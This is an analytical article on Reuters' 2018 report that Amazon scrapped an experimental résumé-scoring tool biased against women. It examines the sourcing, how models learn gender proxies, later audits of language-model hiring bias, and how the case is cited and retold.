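# Reuters' 2018 report on Amazon's abandoned hiring tool and its bias against women

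## What did Reuters report about Amazon's hiring tool, and what did Amazon say?

On 10 October 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had built and then abandoned an experimental machine-learning tool that scored job candidates and marked down résumés containing the word "women's". *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Jeffrey Dastin, 2018) relied on five anonymous sources who knew the project, and no outsider has examined the software. Amazon declined to discuss the tool's problems and denied that its recruiters had used it to evaluate anyone.

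Résumé-scoring software gives each résumé a score based on its text, so that recruiters can start with the highest-scoring candidates. Programmers can write the scoring rule by hand, for instance by adding a point for a relevant degree. A machine-learning model derives the rule from past examples, called training data, by identifying words and other features associated with success. If most of those examples came from men, the rule may favour men.

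Employers can use such scores at several points in hiring. Upturn (2018), a US group that studies technology and equity, describes hiring as a series of small decisions that ends in an offer or a rejection. Sourcing comes near the start and is the search for people the company might invite to apply. Screening comes later and sorts the people who have applied. The Amazon tool, as Reuters' sources described it, was involved in both.

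### The tool and its faults

Amazon began work on the tool in 2014, when computing power had become cheap and machine learning was in fashion across the technology industry. The company was also about to hire heavily, and its headcount more than tripled between June 2015 and the autumn of 2018, to 575,700. It set up a team at its engineering hub in Edinburgh, and the team grew to around a dozen people. One source described the goal as a "holy grail", an engine that would take 100 résumés and pick out the best five for Amazon to hire. The tool gave candidates between one and five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon's site.

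The star ratings came from 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. The team taught each model to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data were résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. Dastin does not give the percentage of men, and according to a note to the article's graphic, Amazon did not disclose how many of its technical staff were women. The BBC put the company's whole workforce at 60% male, in a story that the Ghanaian site Citinewsroom republished as *Amazon scrapped ‘sexist AI’ tool* (Allotey, 2018). That figure covers every kind of job, so it gives little idea of who had applied for engineering posts.

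By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not scoring candidates for software developer and other technical posts in a gender-neutral way. The models lowered the score of résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants share, such as the ability to write code in various languages, and favoured candidates who used verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". These verbs acted as proxies for gender, meaning that they carried information about it without stating it.

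Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to "women's" and the college names. The sources said the models could still find other discriminatory ways to sort people. Dastin does not report whether the team also corrected for the verbs.

The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. One source said Amazon still used a much reduced version of the engine for simple chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles from databases. Another said a new team had formed in Edinburgh to try automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

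### How firm the details are

Dastin had five sources, a good number for a story about an internal project, but not all of them vouched for every part of it. He was fairly careful to attribute each claim.

| Detail | Whom Dastin credits |
|---|---|
| Amazon had built résumé-reviewing programs since 2014 | Five people |
| The tool gave one to five stars | "Some of the people" |
| The engine was to pick the top five of 100 résumés | One person |
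| The models downgraded graduates of two women's colleges | "People familiar with the matter" |
| The models favoured "executed" and "captured" | One person |
| Recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone | "The people" |
| The tool often recommended unqualified candidates | "The people" |
| A reduced version removes duplicate profiles | One person |
| A new team is at work in Edinburgh | One other person |

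Reuters does not directly attribute the best-known detail, the penalty on "women's". The next sentence, on the colleges, is attributed, and a reader has to assume that the attribution covers both. Reuters also states the year 2015 and the ten years of résumés as fact, presumably on the word of the same people.

It is also unclear who these people were. Dastin calls them people "familiar with the effort", which could include engineers, managers and recruiters. The BBC story that Allotey republished describes them as members of the team, which goes further than Reuters did.

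Reuters published no internal documents, code or sample scores, so it is unknown whether the word "women's" lowered a candidate's rating by a fraction of a star or by several stars. Reuters also did not report how many of the 500 models applied the penalty, or whether the models learned to predict interviews, job offers or something else. It gave no error rates and no count of the women whose résumés the tool scored.

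The evidence that the tool was biased is stronger than this list suggests, because Amazon never denied the bias. The company's public statement addressed only the tool's use. A source at Amazon acknowledged the gender problem to the technology site The Verge, saying that it was one of several and that the company had eventually fixed it. It is unclear how complete the fix was. Reuters' sources described edits to particular terms, with no assurance that the rest of the tool was unbiased, and neither side published a test that would settle the question.

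### Whether recruiters used the tool

Reuters' sources said that Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires, but never relied solely on its rankings. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". According to Dastin, the company did not elaborate on this or dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. It sent the same sentence to other newsrooms. Gizmodo's *Amazon’s Secret AI Hiring Tool Reportedly ‘Penalized’ Resumes With the Word ‘Women’s’* quotes a spokesperson's message that consisted only of that sentence.

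Journalists interpreted the sentence differently. Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) presented it as a rebuttal of the sources' claims about recruiters. The Verge took it as confirmation that the program had never been used officially, a weaker claim that doesn't rule out unofficial use.

Both statements can be true if "evaluate" has a narrow meaning. The sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires, which sounds like sourcing. A recruiter might have glanced through a list of suggested people, picked some to follow up with, and then judged each of them without the tool. Amazon could then fairly say that the software hadn't evaluated anyone for the recruiter. It could say the same if recruiters saw the rankings only in a trial and no decisions depended on them.

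In the ordinary sense of "evaluate", though, the statements conflict. A recruiter who opens a five-star profile and skips a two-star one has used the stars to evaluate both people. Saying that recruiters never relied *solely* on the rankings also suggests that they relied on them somewhat. Amazon declined to elaborate, so it remains unclear how the statements fit together and whether any woman lost a job or an interview because of the tool.

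The article is unclear about which task the tool performed. Dastin opens with programs that review applicants' résumés, which is screening, and the wish to pick five out of 100 also fits screening. Further down, the Edinburgh team's goal is software that could crawl the web and spot people worth recruiting, which is sourcing. The models may have learned from old applications and then scored profiles from the web, or the team may have built separate systems or changed its plans along the way.

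A woman whom a sourcing tool ranks low never hears that Amazon considered her, while one who gets a low score in screening at least knows that she applied and was turned down. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Reuters that even applicants might never find out that an employer had used automated hiring, which would make it extremely difficult to sue.

### Two versions of the article

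Many copies of the story do not include Amazon's denial. In Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a reprint dated 10 October, Amazon declines to comment on the engine or its challenges and says it is committed to workplace diversity and equality. The same paragraph appears in Oman Observer's *Amazon scraps gender-biased secret AI recruiting tool* (2018) and, a day later, in BusinessLIVE's *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool that turned into a misogynist* (2018). The other version has the denial instead of the line about diversity, and adds that Amazon did not elaborate and did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations. The difference does not come from newspapers trimming the story, because a complete copy of Dastin's article without the denial, preserved on a blog, otherwise matches the version with the denial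 almost word for word.

Neither text has a note about the change, and the order in which they appeared is therefore an inference. The evidence for it is good:

- The Oman Observer reprint, which lacks the denial, has a time stamp of 7:10 pm on 10 October. The earliest dated reprint with the denial is RNZ's *Amazon scraps sexist AI recruiting tool* (2018), from New Zealand, at 8:32 pm on 11 October. If both stamps are in local time, about sixteen hours lie between them.
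- Fortune's article by Meyer (2018), in *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, went up at 6 am New York time on 10 October. A note at its foot explains that Fortune updated it later to include Amazon's statement.
- The version with the denial is the one that lasted. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, holds a copy of Reuters' own page from March 2026, and the denial is in it.

So Amazon almost certainly made its statement after the story was out, and Reuters added it. Reuters probably first published the story on the evening of 9 October, US time. A copy of the Dastin article on a French university's website is stamped 5:12 am on 10 October, which, if that is Paris time, was shortly after 11 pm on 9 October in New York. Women's Media Center's *Amazon’s now-defunct AI hiring tool was anti-woman* also dates the story to Tuesday, which was the 9th.

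When Reuters added Amazon's denial, it left its sources' sentence about recruiters unchanged. The editors evidently did not think Amazon's statement had refuted it. The addition also explains why some early accounts, including the BBC story that Allotey republished on 11 October, reported that Amazon had not responded.

### Why Amazon ended the project

The British trade magazine Recruiter gave a fuller version of Amazon's side. According to its article *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, the project never left a trial or development phase and never reached a larger group of users. The magazine understood that Amazon dropped the project for many reasons, including that it never returned strong candidates for the roles.

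Recruiter names no source for this. Its wording is close to that of The Verge's source at Amazon, who also mentioned trials, no roll-out to larger groups and several reasons for the closure. The Russian state broadcaster RT attributed the lines about the trial phase and the lack of strong candidates to an Amazon spokesperson, in a passage it added to *Sexist AI* within two days of publication. RT is a weak source, but the three accounts together make it likely that all of them came from Amazon. They are best read as the company's own version, and they do not confirm one another. They also do not contradict Reuters' sources on the main point, since recruiters would normally look at a recruiting tool's recommendations during a trial.

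Reuters and Amazon differ less on why the project closed than the headlines suggest. Dastin reports that the tool was biased and that there was concern that edits could not rule out further discrimination. He also reports that problems with the underlying data led the tool to often recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results returned "almost at random". The article mentions the end of the project twice. After discussing the bias, Dastin writes that Amazon disbanded the team because executives had "lost hope" in the project. After discussing the unqualified candidates, he writes that Amazon shut the project down, with the technology returning near-random results. The article does not rank the two failings, and its headline mentions only the bias.

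A hiring tool can be both random and biased. Its scores can contain almost no information about whether someone would make a good engineer and still drop whenever the word "women's" appears in a résumé. If Amazon's tool worked this way, removing the penalty for that word would have made it fairer between men and women without making it any better at finding engineers.

The dates are weak evidence that bias was not the only reason the project ended. Amazon knew of the problem by 2015 but kept the team together until about late 2016, editing the programs in the meantime. Executives who thought the bias was fatal could have stopped sooner, but they may equally have given the engineers time to fix it and lost hope when the edits gave no assurance that it was gone. Axios wrote that Amazon had dissolved the team "in part" because the system was not surfacing useful candidates, and the published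 evidence supports no more definite conclusion.

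## How can a hiring model learn to mark down women, and do current systems do so?

Reuters reported that most of the résumés behind the Amazon tool came from men, but a mostly male training set does not by itself teach a model to mark down women. The result also depends on the label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict, and on the comparison group, which is the people it learns to distinguish from the successful examples. The 2018 report does not identify the label or the comparison group used for Amazon's tool.

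### How a penalty can arise

In an invented example, 800 men and 200 women apply to a company. The word "women's" appears on 40 of the women's résumés and none of the men's. If the company hires 10% of each sex, it hires about 4 of the 40 applicants whose résumés contain the word and 96 of the other 960, which is 10% of each group. The word doesn't help predict who is hired, so a model that learns from these outcomes will give it no weight, even though four in five applicants were men.

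Now suppose the company hired 10% of the men but only 5% of the women. Two of the 40 résumés with the word led to a hire (5%), compared with 88 of the other 960 (9.2%), so the model learns to penalize the word. The gap in hiring rates causes the penalty, and the male majority matters much less. With 500 applicants of each sex and everything else the same, 5% of résumés with the word would still lead to a hire, compared with 7.8% of the rest. Balancing the number of men and women in the training data would therefore shrink the penalty but not remove it.

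The gap in hiring rates could arise even without prejudiced recruiters. If women applied more often than men for posts with a lot of competition, a model without data on the posts would learn the same penalty. Amazon's separate models for different jobs and places would have reduced this problem.

A model can also learn a penalty when nobody has treated any woman worse. Some models have no record of who succeeded and who failed, so they learn to distinguish a company's own people from a wider population. In the example, "women's" appears on 4% of past applicants' résumés. In a population that is half female, with the word on a fifth of women's résumés as before, it appears on 10%. A simple model gives each word a weight equal to the natural logarithm of the first frequency divided by the second. Here the weight is ln 0.4 = −0.92, which lowers the score entirely because most past applicants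 were men. One of the Edinburgh team's reported goals was a tool that crawls the web for recruits. Such a tool could well work like this, since people who never applied have no hiring outcome to learn from.

Chance can also produce a penalty, because the word is rare. Even if the company hires both sexes at the same 10% rate, the probability that two or fewer of the 40 succeed is 22%, and the probability that six or more do is 21%. Among Amazon's 500 models, chance alone would probably have led some to penalize the word and others to reward it. Reuters' sources described only penalties, which suggests a more systematic cause.

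Later writers have tended to supply the training label that Reuters' 2018 report leaves out. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) write in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* that the Amazon tool learned from historical hiring data that men were more likely to be hired. That is plausible, but the Reuters report mentions only the résumés that people had sent in.

### Why deleting the word is not enough

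The edit Amazon reportedly made for the word "women's" would have left other clues to gender in place. Suppose that, at the company that hires 10% of men and 5% of women, "executed" appears on 30% of the men's résumés and 15% of the women's. Résumés with the verb then succeed 9.4% of the time and those without it 8.8%. The model learns to give "executed" a small bonus, although the verb has no bearing on ability, and deleting "women's" does not remove the bonus.

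A difference of 0.6 percentage points is small, but the Amazon tool drew on thousands of terms, and the effects of weak proxies add up. Suppose five verbs each appear independently at those rates. A résumé with all five then has a 99% probability of coming from a man, and a résumé with none of them has a 60% probability. The expected hiring rates are now 10% and 8%, respectively.

Real résumés contain a good deal of this information. Parasurama and Sedoc obtained 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US IT firms. They matched men with women who had the same level of degree and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of the man's, which left 174,000 résumés from each sex. They then trained models to predict the applicant's sex and measured their accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen man's résumé a higher "male"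 score than a randomly chosen woman's. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

After the researchers removed names, contact details, hobbies and gendered words such as "waitress", a simple model based on word counts still reached 0.75, and a neural network that uses context reached 0.82. Among people who had applied for the same job, the figures were 0.72 and 0.80. The network's strongest clues to a woman's résumé included "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, and Amazon's models reportedly picked up on two such colleges. The network's top 20 verbs for men included "overhauled" and "surpassed" but not "executed" or "captured", the verbs in the Reuters story, which may therefore have been peculiar to Amazon's data.

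The researchers then deleted the terms that most revealed gender, in stages. Removing 10,000 of them only lowered the network's AUC to 0.72, and it took 40,000 to reach 0.54. They also trained a screening model to predict which applicants got a callback, and its performance began to drop once the AUC for gender fell below about 0.7. An employer could therefore remove some of the gender information, but not most of it, without making the screening model worse. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, since the researchers did not retrain the network after each deletion, and a retrained one might have found other clues to gender.

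Newer work extends the result to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge amounts of text and can judge a résumé by following written instructions. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women of four ethnic groups to 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. LLMs inferred gender with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) between 0.91 and 0.98. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, the score was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, and 0.98 with all four kinds of detail. The researchers chose deliberately stereotyped markers, such as "Building custom PCs" for men and "Baking pastries" for women, so gender would probably be harder to infer from ordinary résumés.

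LLMs can also add proxies for gender to the résumés they write. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, changing only the candidate's name. After the researchers removed the names and neutralised gendered word forms, a simple classifier could still tell which résumés the models had written for women, with an AUC of 0.90 for ChatGPT and 0.915 for Gemini. The main clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more for women. The researchers caution that recoverable gender is not evidence of discrimination, which would also require a screening system to act on it.

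### How a model ends up both random and biased

A model can easily have both of the Amazon tool's reported faults, near-random results and bias. If the label it is trained to predict is a past recruiter's decision, it learns to imitate recruiters, who may have been poor judges of engineers. Skills that nearly every applicant lists cannot distinguish good candidates from bad ones. But many details in a résumé can indicate gender, and a model will use them if the label is at all correlated with gender.

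Even a small bias in scores can sharply reduce the share of women selected. Suppose a tool's scores are random, except that women's are lower by 0.3 of a standard deviation on average. With 800 men and 200 women, gender accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in scores, and a recruiter looking at individual candidates would hardly notice it. But if the recruiter sets a cut-off that 5% of the men pass, only 2.6% of the women pass it, about half the men's rate. Women's relative chance falls further as the cut-off gets stricter, which matters for a tool meant to pick the best five out of 100.

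### Tests of large language models

Researchers cannot run the Amazon tool, but they can test the LLMs that employers might now use for the same task. Most of these tests find a small preference for women. The preference depends on how the test signals gender, though, and some tests find a preference for men.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest comparison of model generations. It is a paired-résumé audit, which compares decisions on candidates who are identical except for a signal such as the name. The researchers used about 6,000 entry-level US job postings and asked 13 models to answer "yes" or "no" to advancing each candidate to a phone screen. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman.

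GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. The name made no difference in about 95% of pairs, but the model advanced only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. Because it accepted 91% of all candidates, this small gap meant that it rejected women almost a quarter more often than men. Ten of the twelve models released since favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points. The other two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap.

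Gao and colleagues read this as a reversal between generations and suggest that developers' later training of the models, meant to shape their behaviour, caused it. The tilt towards women in the newer models is well supported. The reversal is less so, because a single model represents the older generation. The audit has other limits:

- A first name was the only sign of gender, so the audit did not test proxies such as clubs, colleges or verbs.
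- The models saw the firm, job title, place and date, but no job description.
- All the jobs were entry-level, and a yes-or-no answer hides differences in ranking.
- The researchers tested bare models under one prompt. A commercial product may add its own instructions, filters and human review.

Other name-based tests also found that LLMs favoured women. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five LLMs 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale, and the gap was significant for every model except Llama 3.3. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference, but removing the name almost eliminated the gap. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large randomised experiment in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. An advantage in screening may not carry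 over to pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that older models, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, were more likely to hire women, yet most recommended lower salaries for women than for men with the same résumé.

The contrary evidence comes largely from tests that give the model more information than a name. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which job descriptions in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise. ChatGPT reproduced this gendered framing when it assessed candidates. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) gave six mid-sized open models 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked them to choose between an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". Women got fewer callbacks in male-dominated occupations such as construction, and more in personal care.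 An audit without job descriptions could easily miss much of this pattern.

Tan and colleagues found a preference for men when hobbies and activities, rather than names, signalled gender. When 18 LLMs scored each résumé separately, the male versions ranked above the female ones in all four ethnic groups, by about one place out of eight. In head-to-head comparisons, men came out ahead among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but behind among Indian and Malay ones. Some of the markers may also indicate skill, as a robotics club might. Still, this is the closest of these tests to the Amazon case, where the reported problem was a phrase like "women's chess club captain" rather than a first name. One possible explanation for the conflict is that developers have trained their models to be careful with obvious signs of gender, but this care does not extend to proxies, though none of these studies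 tests that directly.

The size of the gap also depends on the format of the question. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi reversed the order of "Mr." and "Ms." in the prompt, the share of callbacks that one model, Ministral, gave to women rose from 1.4% to 99.9%. Another, Llama-3.1, stayed at 41%. They state in their abstract that most models favour men, but in the original order three of the six favoured men and three favoured women. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that forcing a model to pick one of two résumés can by itself produce a large apparent bias, with one group selected at 0.39 times the rate of another. The audit by Gao and colleagues avoids this problem because its models judged one candidate at a time.

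### Evidence from real applications

All of these audits use invented candidates, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all scored by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and the models do not use résumés. For each role, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random profiles in its database. The training is much like that of the invented model that learned to tell a company's own people from a wider population, so a workforce dominated by one group could bias the scores in that group's favor. Pymetrics says it tries to remove such bias from each model.

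The researchers tested for adverse impact as US guidelines define it, which is when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics passed this test, recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.6% of individual positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. The 10.6% figure is corrected for the false positives expected when testing hundreds of positions; without that correction it would be 17.6%.

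Pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps because they can cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Overall, it could still recommend men and women at equal rates.

The pymetrics results look much better on gender. The models recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men, and there was adverse impact against women in only 17 positions, or 1.75% of those tested, and against men in one. Black women fared worse, with adverse impact in 8.5% of positions, but the figure for Black men was a similar 9.7%, which suggests a disparity by race more than by gender.

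These figures measure something different from the LLM audits. Real applicants differ in how they play the games, and the researchers had no independent measure of how well anyone would do the job, so the size of a gap in selection rates does not show whether a model treated equal candidates equally. About half of the applicants gave no gender, and the data end in 2022. The study is good evidence that one widely used vendor did not mark down women on a large scale, but it provides little evidence about tools that read résumés.

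## What is the report cited to show, and is it retold accurately?

The systems researchers test today work differently from the Amazon tool, but many papers about them still begin with it. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, call it "a notorious example" in their introduction. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, cite Dastin in their first paragraph. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) lists the case first in a table of bias incidents in hiring. Dastin's article is also the first reference in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), which isn't about résumés.

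The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms linked to AI. Its entry on the case, *Incident 37*, lists 34 press reports, 30 of them from 2018. Two of the 34 are copies of Dastin's article and most of the others retell it, so the total shows how widely the story was reported, not how much evidence there is for it.

Teachers use the story too. Kirsten Martin, a professor of technology ethics at the University of Notre Dame, reprinted the article as the opening reading of a chapter on discrimination in a textbook, *Ethics of Data and Analytics* (2022). Leininger and colleagues cite this reprint, so their citation dates the 2018 news story to 2022. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes Dastin in a case study on fairness. *Automated Hiring at Amazon* (Wicks, Budd and colleagues, 2021) is an openly fictionalised case for business students, in which the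 people hired through the tool perform exceptionally well and almost all of them are men. Students have to weigh the tool's effectiveness against its fairness. Amazon never faced that choice, because its real tool reportedly often recommended unqualified people.

### Laundered bias and secrecy

Rachel Goodman, the ACLU lawyer whom Dastin had quoted, published *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (2018) two days after his article. She writes that all such tools look for candidates who resemble a group that a person has designated as qualified, usually current employees. She argues that the tools therefore do not eliminate human bias and are "merely laundering it through software".

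The argument is strong when a model learns from people's choices, but it is unclear whether the Amazon tool did. Goodman writes that it learned from the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers, whom someone had chosen to hire. Dastin reports only that the résumés came from applicants. Unless the team also recorded who was selected, the penalty may have come from comparing applicants with a wider population rather than from prejudice in past hiring decisions. A woman's score drops either way, but the employer would need a better comparison group if the comparison caused the penalty, and a better record of merit if prejudice did.

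Goodman's second argument, about secrecy, extends what she had told Reuters about how hard it is to sue. Vendors keep their software proprietary, and a federal law could make it a crime for outsiders to test employment websites for discrimination. She wanted regulators to examine applicant pools and hiring outcomes as well as the software.

The Amazon case supports this argument better than the first. The company knew of the problem by 2015, and the public learned of it in October 2018 because insiders talked to a reporter. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp, 2020) makes a similar point and proposes that the law require employers who use automated hiring software to publish "algorithmic transparency reports". This duty probably would not have covered the Amazon tool, since Amazon says its recruiters never used it to evaluate anyone.

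### Biased software and biased recruiters

Maude Lavanchy, a research associate at the business school IMD, argues in *Amazon's sexist hiring algorithm could still be better than a human* that even a biased algorithm may improve on the status quo. She says we expect algorithms to decide without discrimination, although humans rarely manage it.

There is good evidence that human recruiters discriminate. Costa and colleagues cite 476 paired tests conducted in Washington and Chicago in 1990, which compared equally qualified Black and white job seekers. The white candidate got further in one in five tests, while the Black candidate alone got the job in only 5%.

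Nobody has compared the Amazon tool with Amazon's recruiters. A fair comparison would give both the same applicants, count the men and women each put forward, and then check how those people did in the job. Dastin has no such figures, and what he does report counts against the tool. If its results were almost random, it was probably worse than a recruiter at finding engineers. Unlike random selection, it also reportedly lowered women's scores.

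Lavanchy's evidence comes from bail decisions. In a 2018 study, an algorithm predicted which defendants would reoffend, and one projection showed 25% less crime and less discrimination among those jailed. A hiring model trained on recruiters' decisions has much less room to improve on recruiters, because it learns to predict their decisions, while the bail algorithm learned to predict what defendants did. Lavanchy adds that the gains would appear only if the algorithm made every decision, but Dastin's sources said that Amazon's recruiters never relied on the tool alone. Human recruiters are the right standard for judging hiring software, but Amazon's tool is a poor example of software that might meet that standard.

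### Whether the case shows a safeguard working

The story can also be read more reassuringly, as one in which Amazon found the bias itself and stopped the project. Dastin's account supports the first part, that Amazon found the bias. Costa and colleagues write that the bias was "only exposed because of concerted attempts by third parties", but this is true only of what the public knew, since Amazon had known for about three years. Dastin does not report whether Amazon found the problem through a routine test, a complaint or luck, so the case is not evidence that any particular check works.

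The second half is weaker, because the team carried on for a year or more after discovering the bias, and the tool's poor recommendations were also part of why Amazon abandoned it. Amazon might have kept a biased tool that was good at finding engineers. It is also not known whether recruiters kept looking at the tool's recommendations for technical jobs while the team was trying to repair it.

Companies that sell hiring software draw a different lesson, that the work is hard and needs specialists. Kurt Heikkinen, chief executive of one such company, Montage, told BigDATAwire (2018) that Amazon's failure should be a wake-up call about the difficulty. Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for another, Eightfold, cite the Amazon case and then compare Eightfold's model with general-purpose LLMs on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. On the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule,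 Eightfold's model scored 0.957 by race, and no LLM scored above 0.809. By gender, the issue in the Amazon case, GPT-4o came closer to parity than Eightfold's model, at 0.997 against 0.933.

### The tool under EU discrimination law

Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues use the Amazon tool in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) to examine which kinds of algorithmic unfairness the law covers. They point out that the tool was not necessarily less accurate for women than for men.

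Accuracy here means agreement with past outcomes. The invented company in the previous section hired 10% of its 800 male applicants and 5% of its 200 female ones. A model that predicts "not hired" for everyone is right about 90% of the men and 95% of the women, so it is more accurate for women but doesn't help them get hired. An employer that checked only whether its error rates were equal could miss the problem.

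Weerts and colleagues attribute the bias to unequal hiring rates, because Amazon had mostly hired men for technical roles. This goes beyond the Reuters report, which gives no hiring rates, and a mostly male intake does not prove that they differed. If they did, there are at least two possible reasons:

- **The record is wrong about merit.** Past hiring decisions are an imperfect measure of how good people are at the job. If recruiters underrated women, a model trained on their decisions will do the same. This offends against formal equality, the principle that gender should play no part in the decision.
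- **The record is right about an unequal world.** Women may have been discouraged from technical work, leaving fewer suitable candidates. Here the objection comes from substantive equality, which also takes account of the unequal positions people start from.

A better measure of merit would correct the first problem but not the second, because the model would then be accurately reproducing a real inequality.

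Weerts and colleagues note Amazon's denial but assume, for the sake of their legal analysis, that the company had deployed the tool in the EU. EU law clearly covers sex discrimination in employment, but it is hard to settle whether this discrimination would be direct or indirect. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex, and the law allows very few exceptions. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

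The tool did not use gender itself as a factor, which suggests indirect discrimination. But the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Dekker* that discrimination on grounds of pregnancy is direct sex discrimination, because pregnancy is inseparably linked to sex. Attendance at a women's college might also be inseparably linked to sex. The Court took a narrower view in *Jyske Finans*, where a lender ran extra identity checks on EU citizens born outside the EU. The checks were not direct discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, because the Court did not consider country of birth inseparable from it.

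The answer also depends on whom the Court compares. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this with employers' bans on religious dress, which disadvantage everyone whose religion requires that dress, but not all religious employees. Similarly, the Amazon tool's penalty for women's colleges would not affect most women, since most never attended one, but nearly everyone it affected would be a woman. The verbs are less closely tied to sex, since plenty of men never write "executed", so a court would more readily treat them as a neutral criterion.

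Weerts and colleagues see a risk that the Court would treat the whole case as indirect discrimination. A claimant would then have to show a "particular disadvantage", for which the Court has no fixed threshold. In *Kalliri*, a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police applicants met this test because it excluded far more women than men. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a two-year employment requirement for compensation after dismissal, and the Court did not consider the women's share to be considerably smaller. The women's rate was 89% of the men's, which is also above the four-fifths threshold in the US guidelines.

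The employer could then argue that the tool's accuracy justified the disadvantage. Weerts and colleagues reply that applicants rarely have the information to contest this, and that accuracy measured against biased decisions is a poor guide to who would do the job well. Amazon would have struggled to make this argument if the tool's results were as close to random as Dastin's sources said.

### Errors in the retellings

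Most of these works correctly report the central claim, that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's". They are less reliable on the training data, the dates and whether Amazon used the tool. Errors appear in campaigners' work, such as Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, and in academic papers, such as *On the Origins of Bias in NLP through the Lens of the Jim Code* (2023).

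| Source | Retelling | Dastin's account |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman | Amazon ended the project "just a year later" | Amazon knew of the bias by 2015 and disbanded the team by the start of 2017 |
| Costa and colleagues | The tool learned from Amazon's "own workforce", mostly "white and male" | It learned from résumés sent to Amazon, mostly by men; race does not come up |
| Costa and colleagues | It was "more likely to decline these candidates a job" | It lowered scores; he reports no rejections |
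| Lavanchy | It learned from "the results of its own predictions" | Nothing on this |
| Privacy International | Amazon "used" it from 2014 to early 2017 | It was experimental, and the extent of recruiters' use is in dispute |
| *On the Origins of Bias in NLP* | It favoured men "even when both had the same skills and qualifications" | No comparison of equally qualified people |
| *Designing for Ethical AI* | It "filtered out" people who had attended women-only colleges | It downgraded graduates of two such colleges |

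Goodman's date makes little difference to her argument, though it makes Amazon look quicker to act than it was. Her claim that the tool learned from Amazon's employees is a more serious mistake. Costa and colleagues cite her on the tool's bias and probably took this claim from her. They add a Forbes article on the make-up of Amazon's staff and conclude that the model associated "non-white and female individuals" with a lack of success. Nothing in Dastin's article supports a claim of racial bias, though their case for transparency doesn't depend on it.

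Lavanchy's addition would weaken her own argument if it were true, because a tool that learns from its own predictions can become more biased over time, which makes it less likely to beat a recruiter. The claim about equal skills is a fair inference for two résumés that differ only in the word "women's", since a penalty on that word would lower the score of the one containing it. It doesn't follow that the tool ranked every woman below an equally qualified man.

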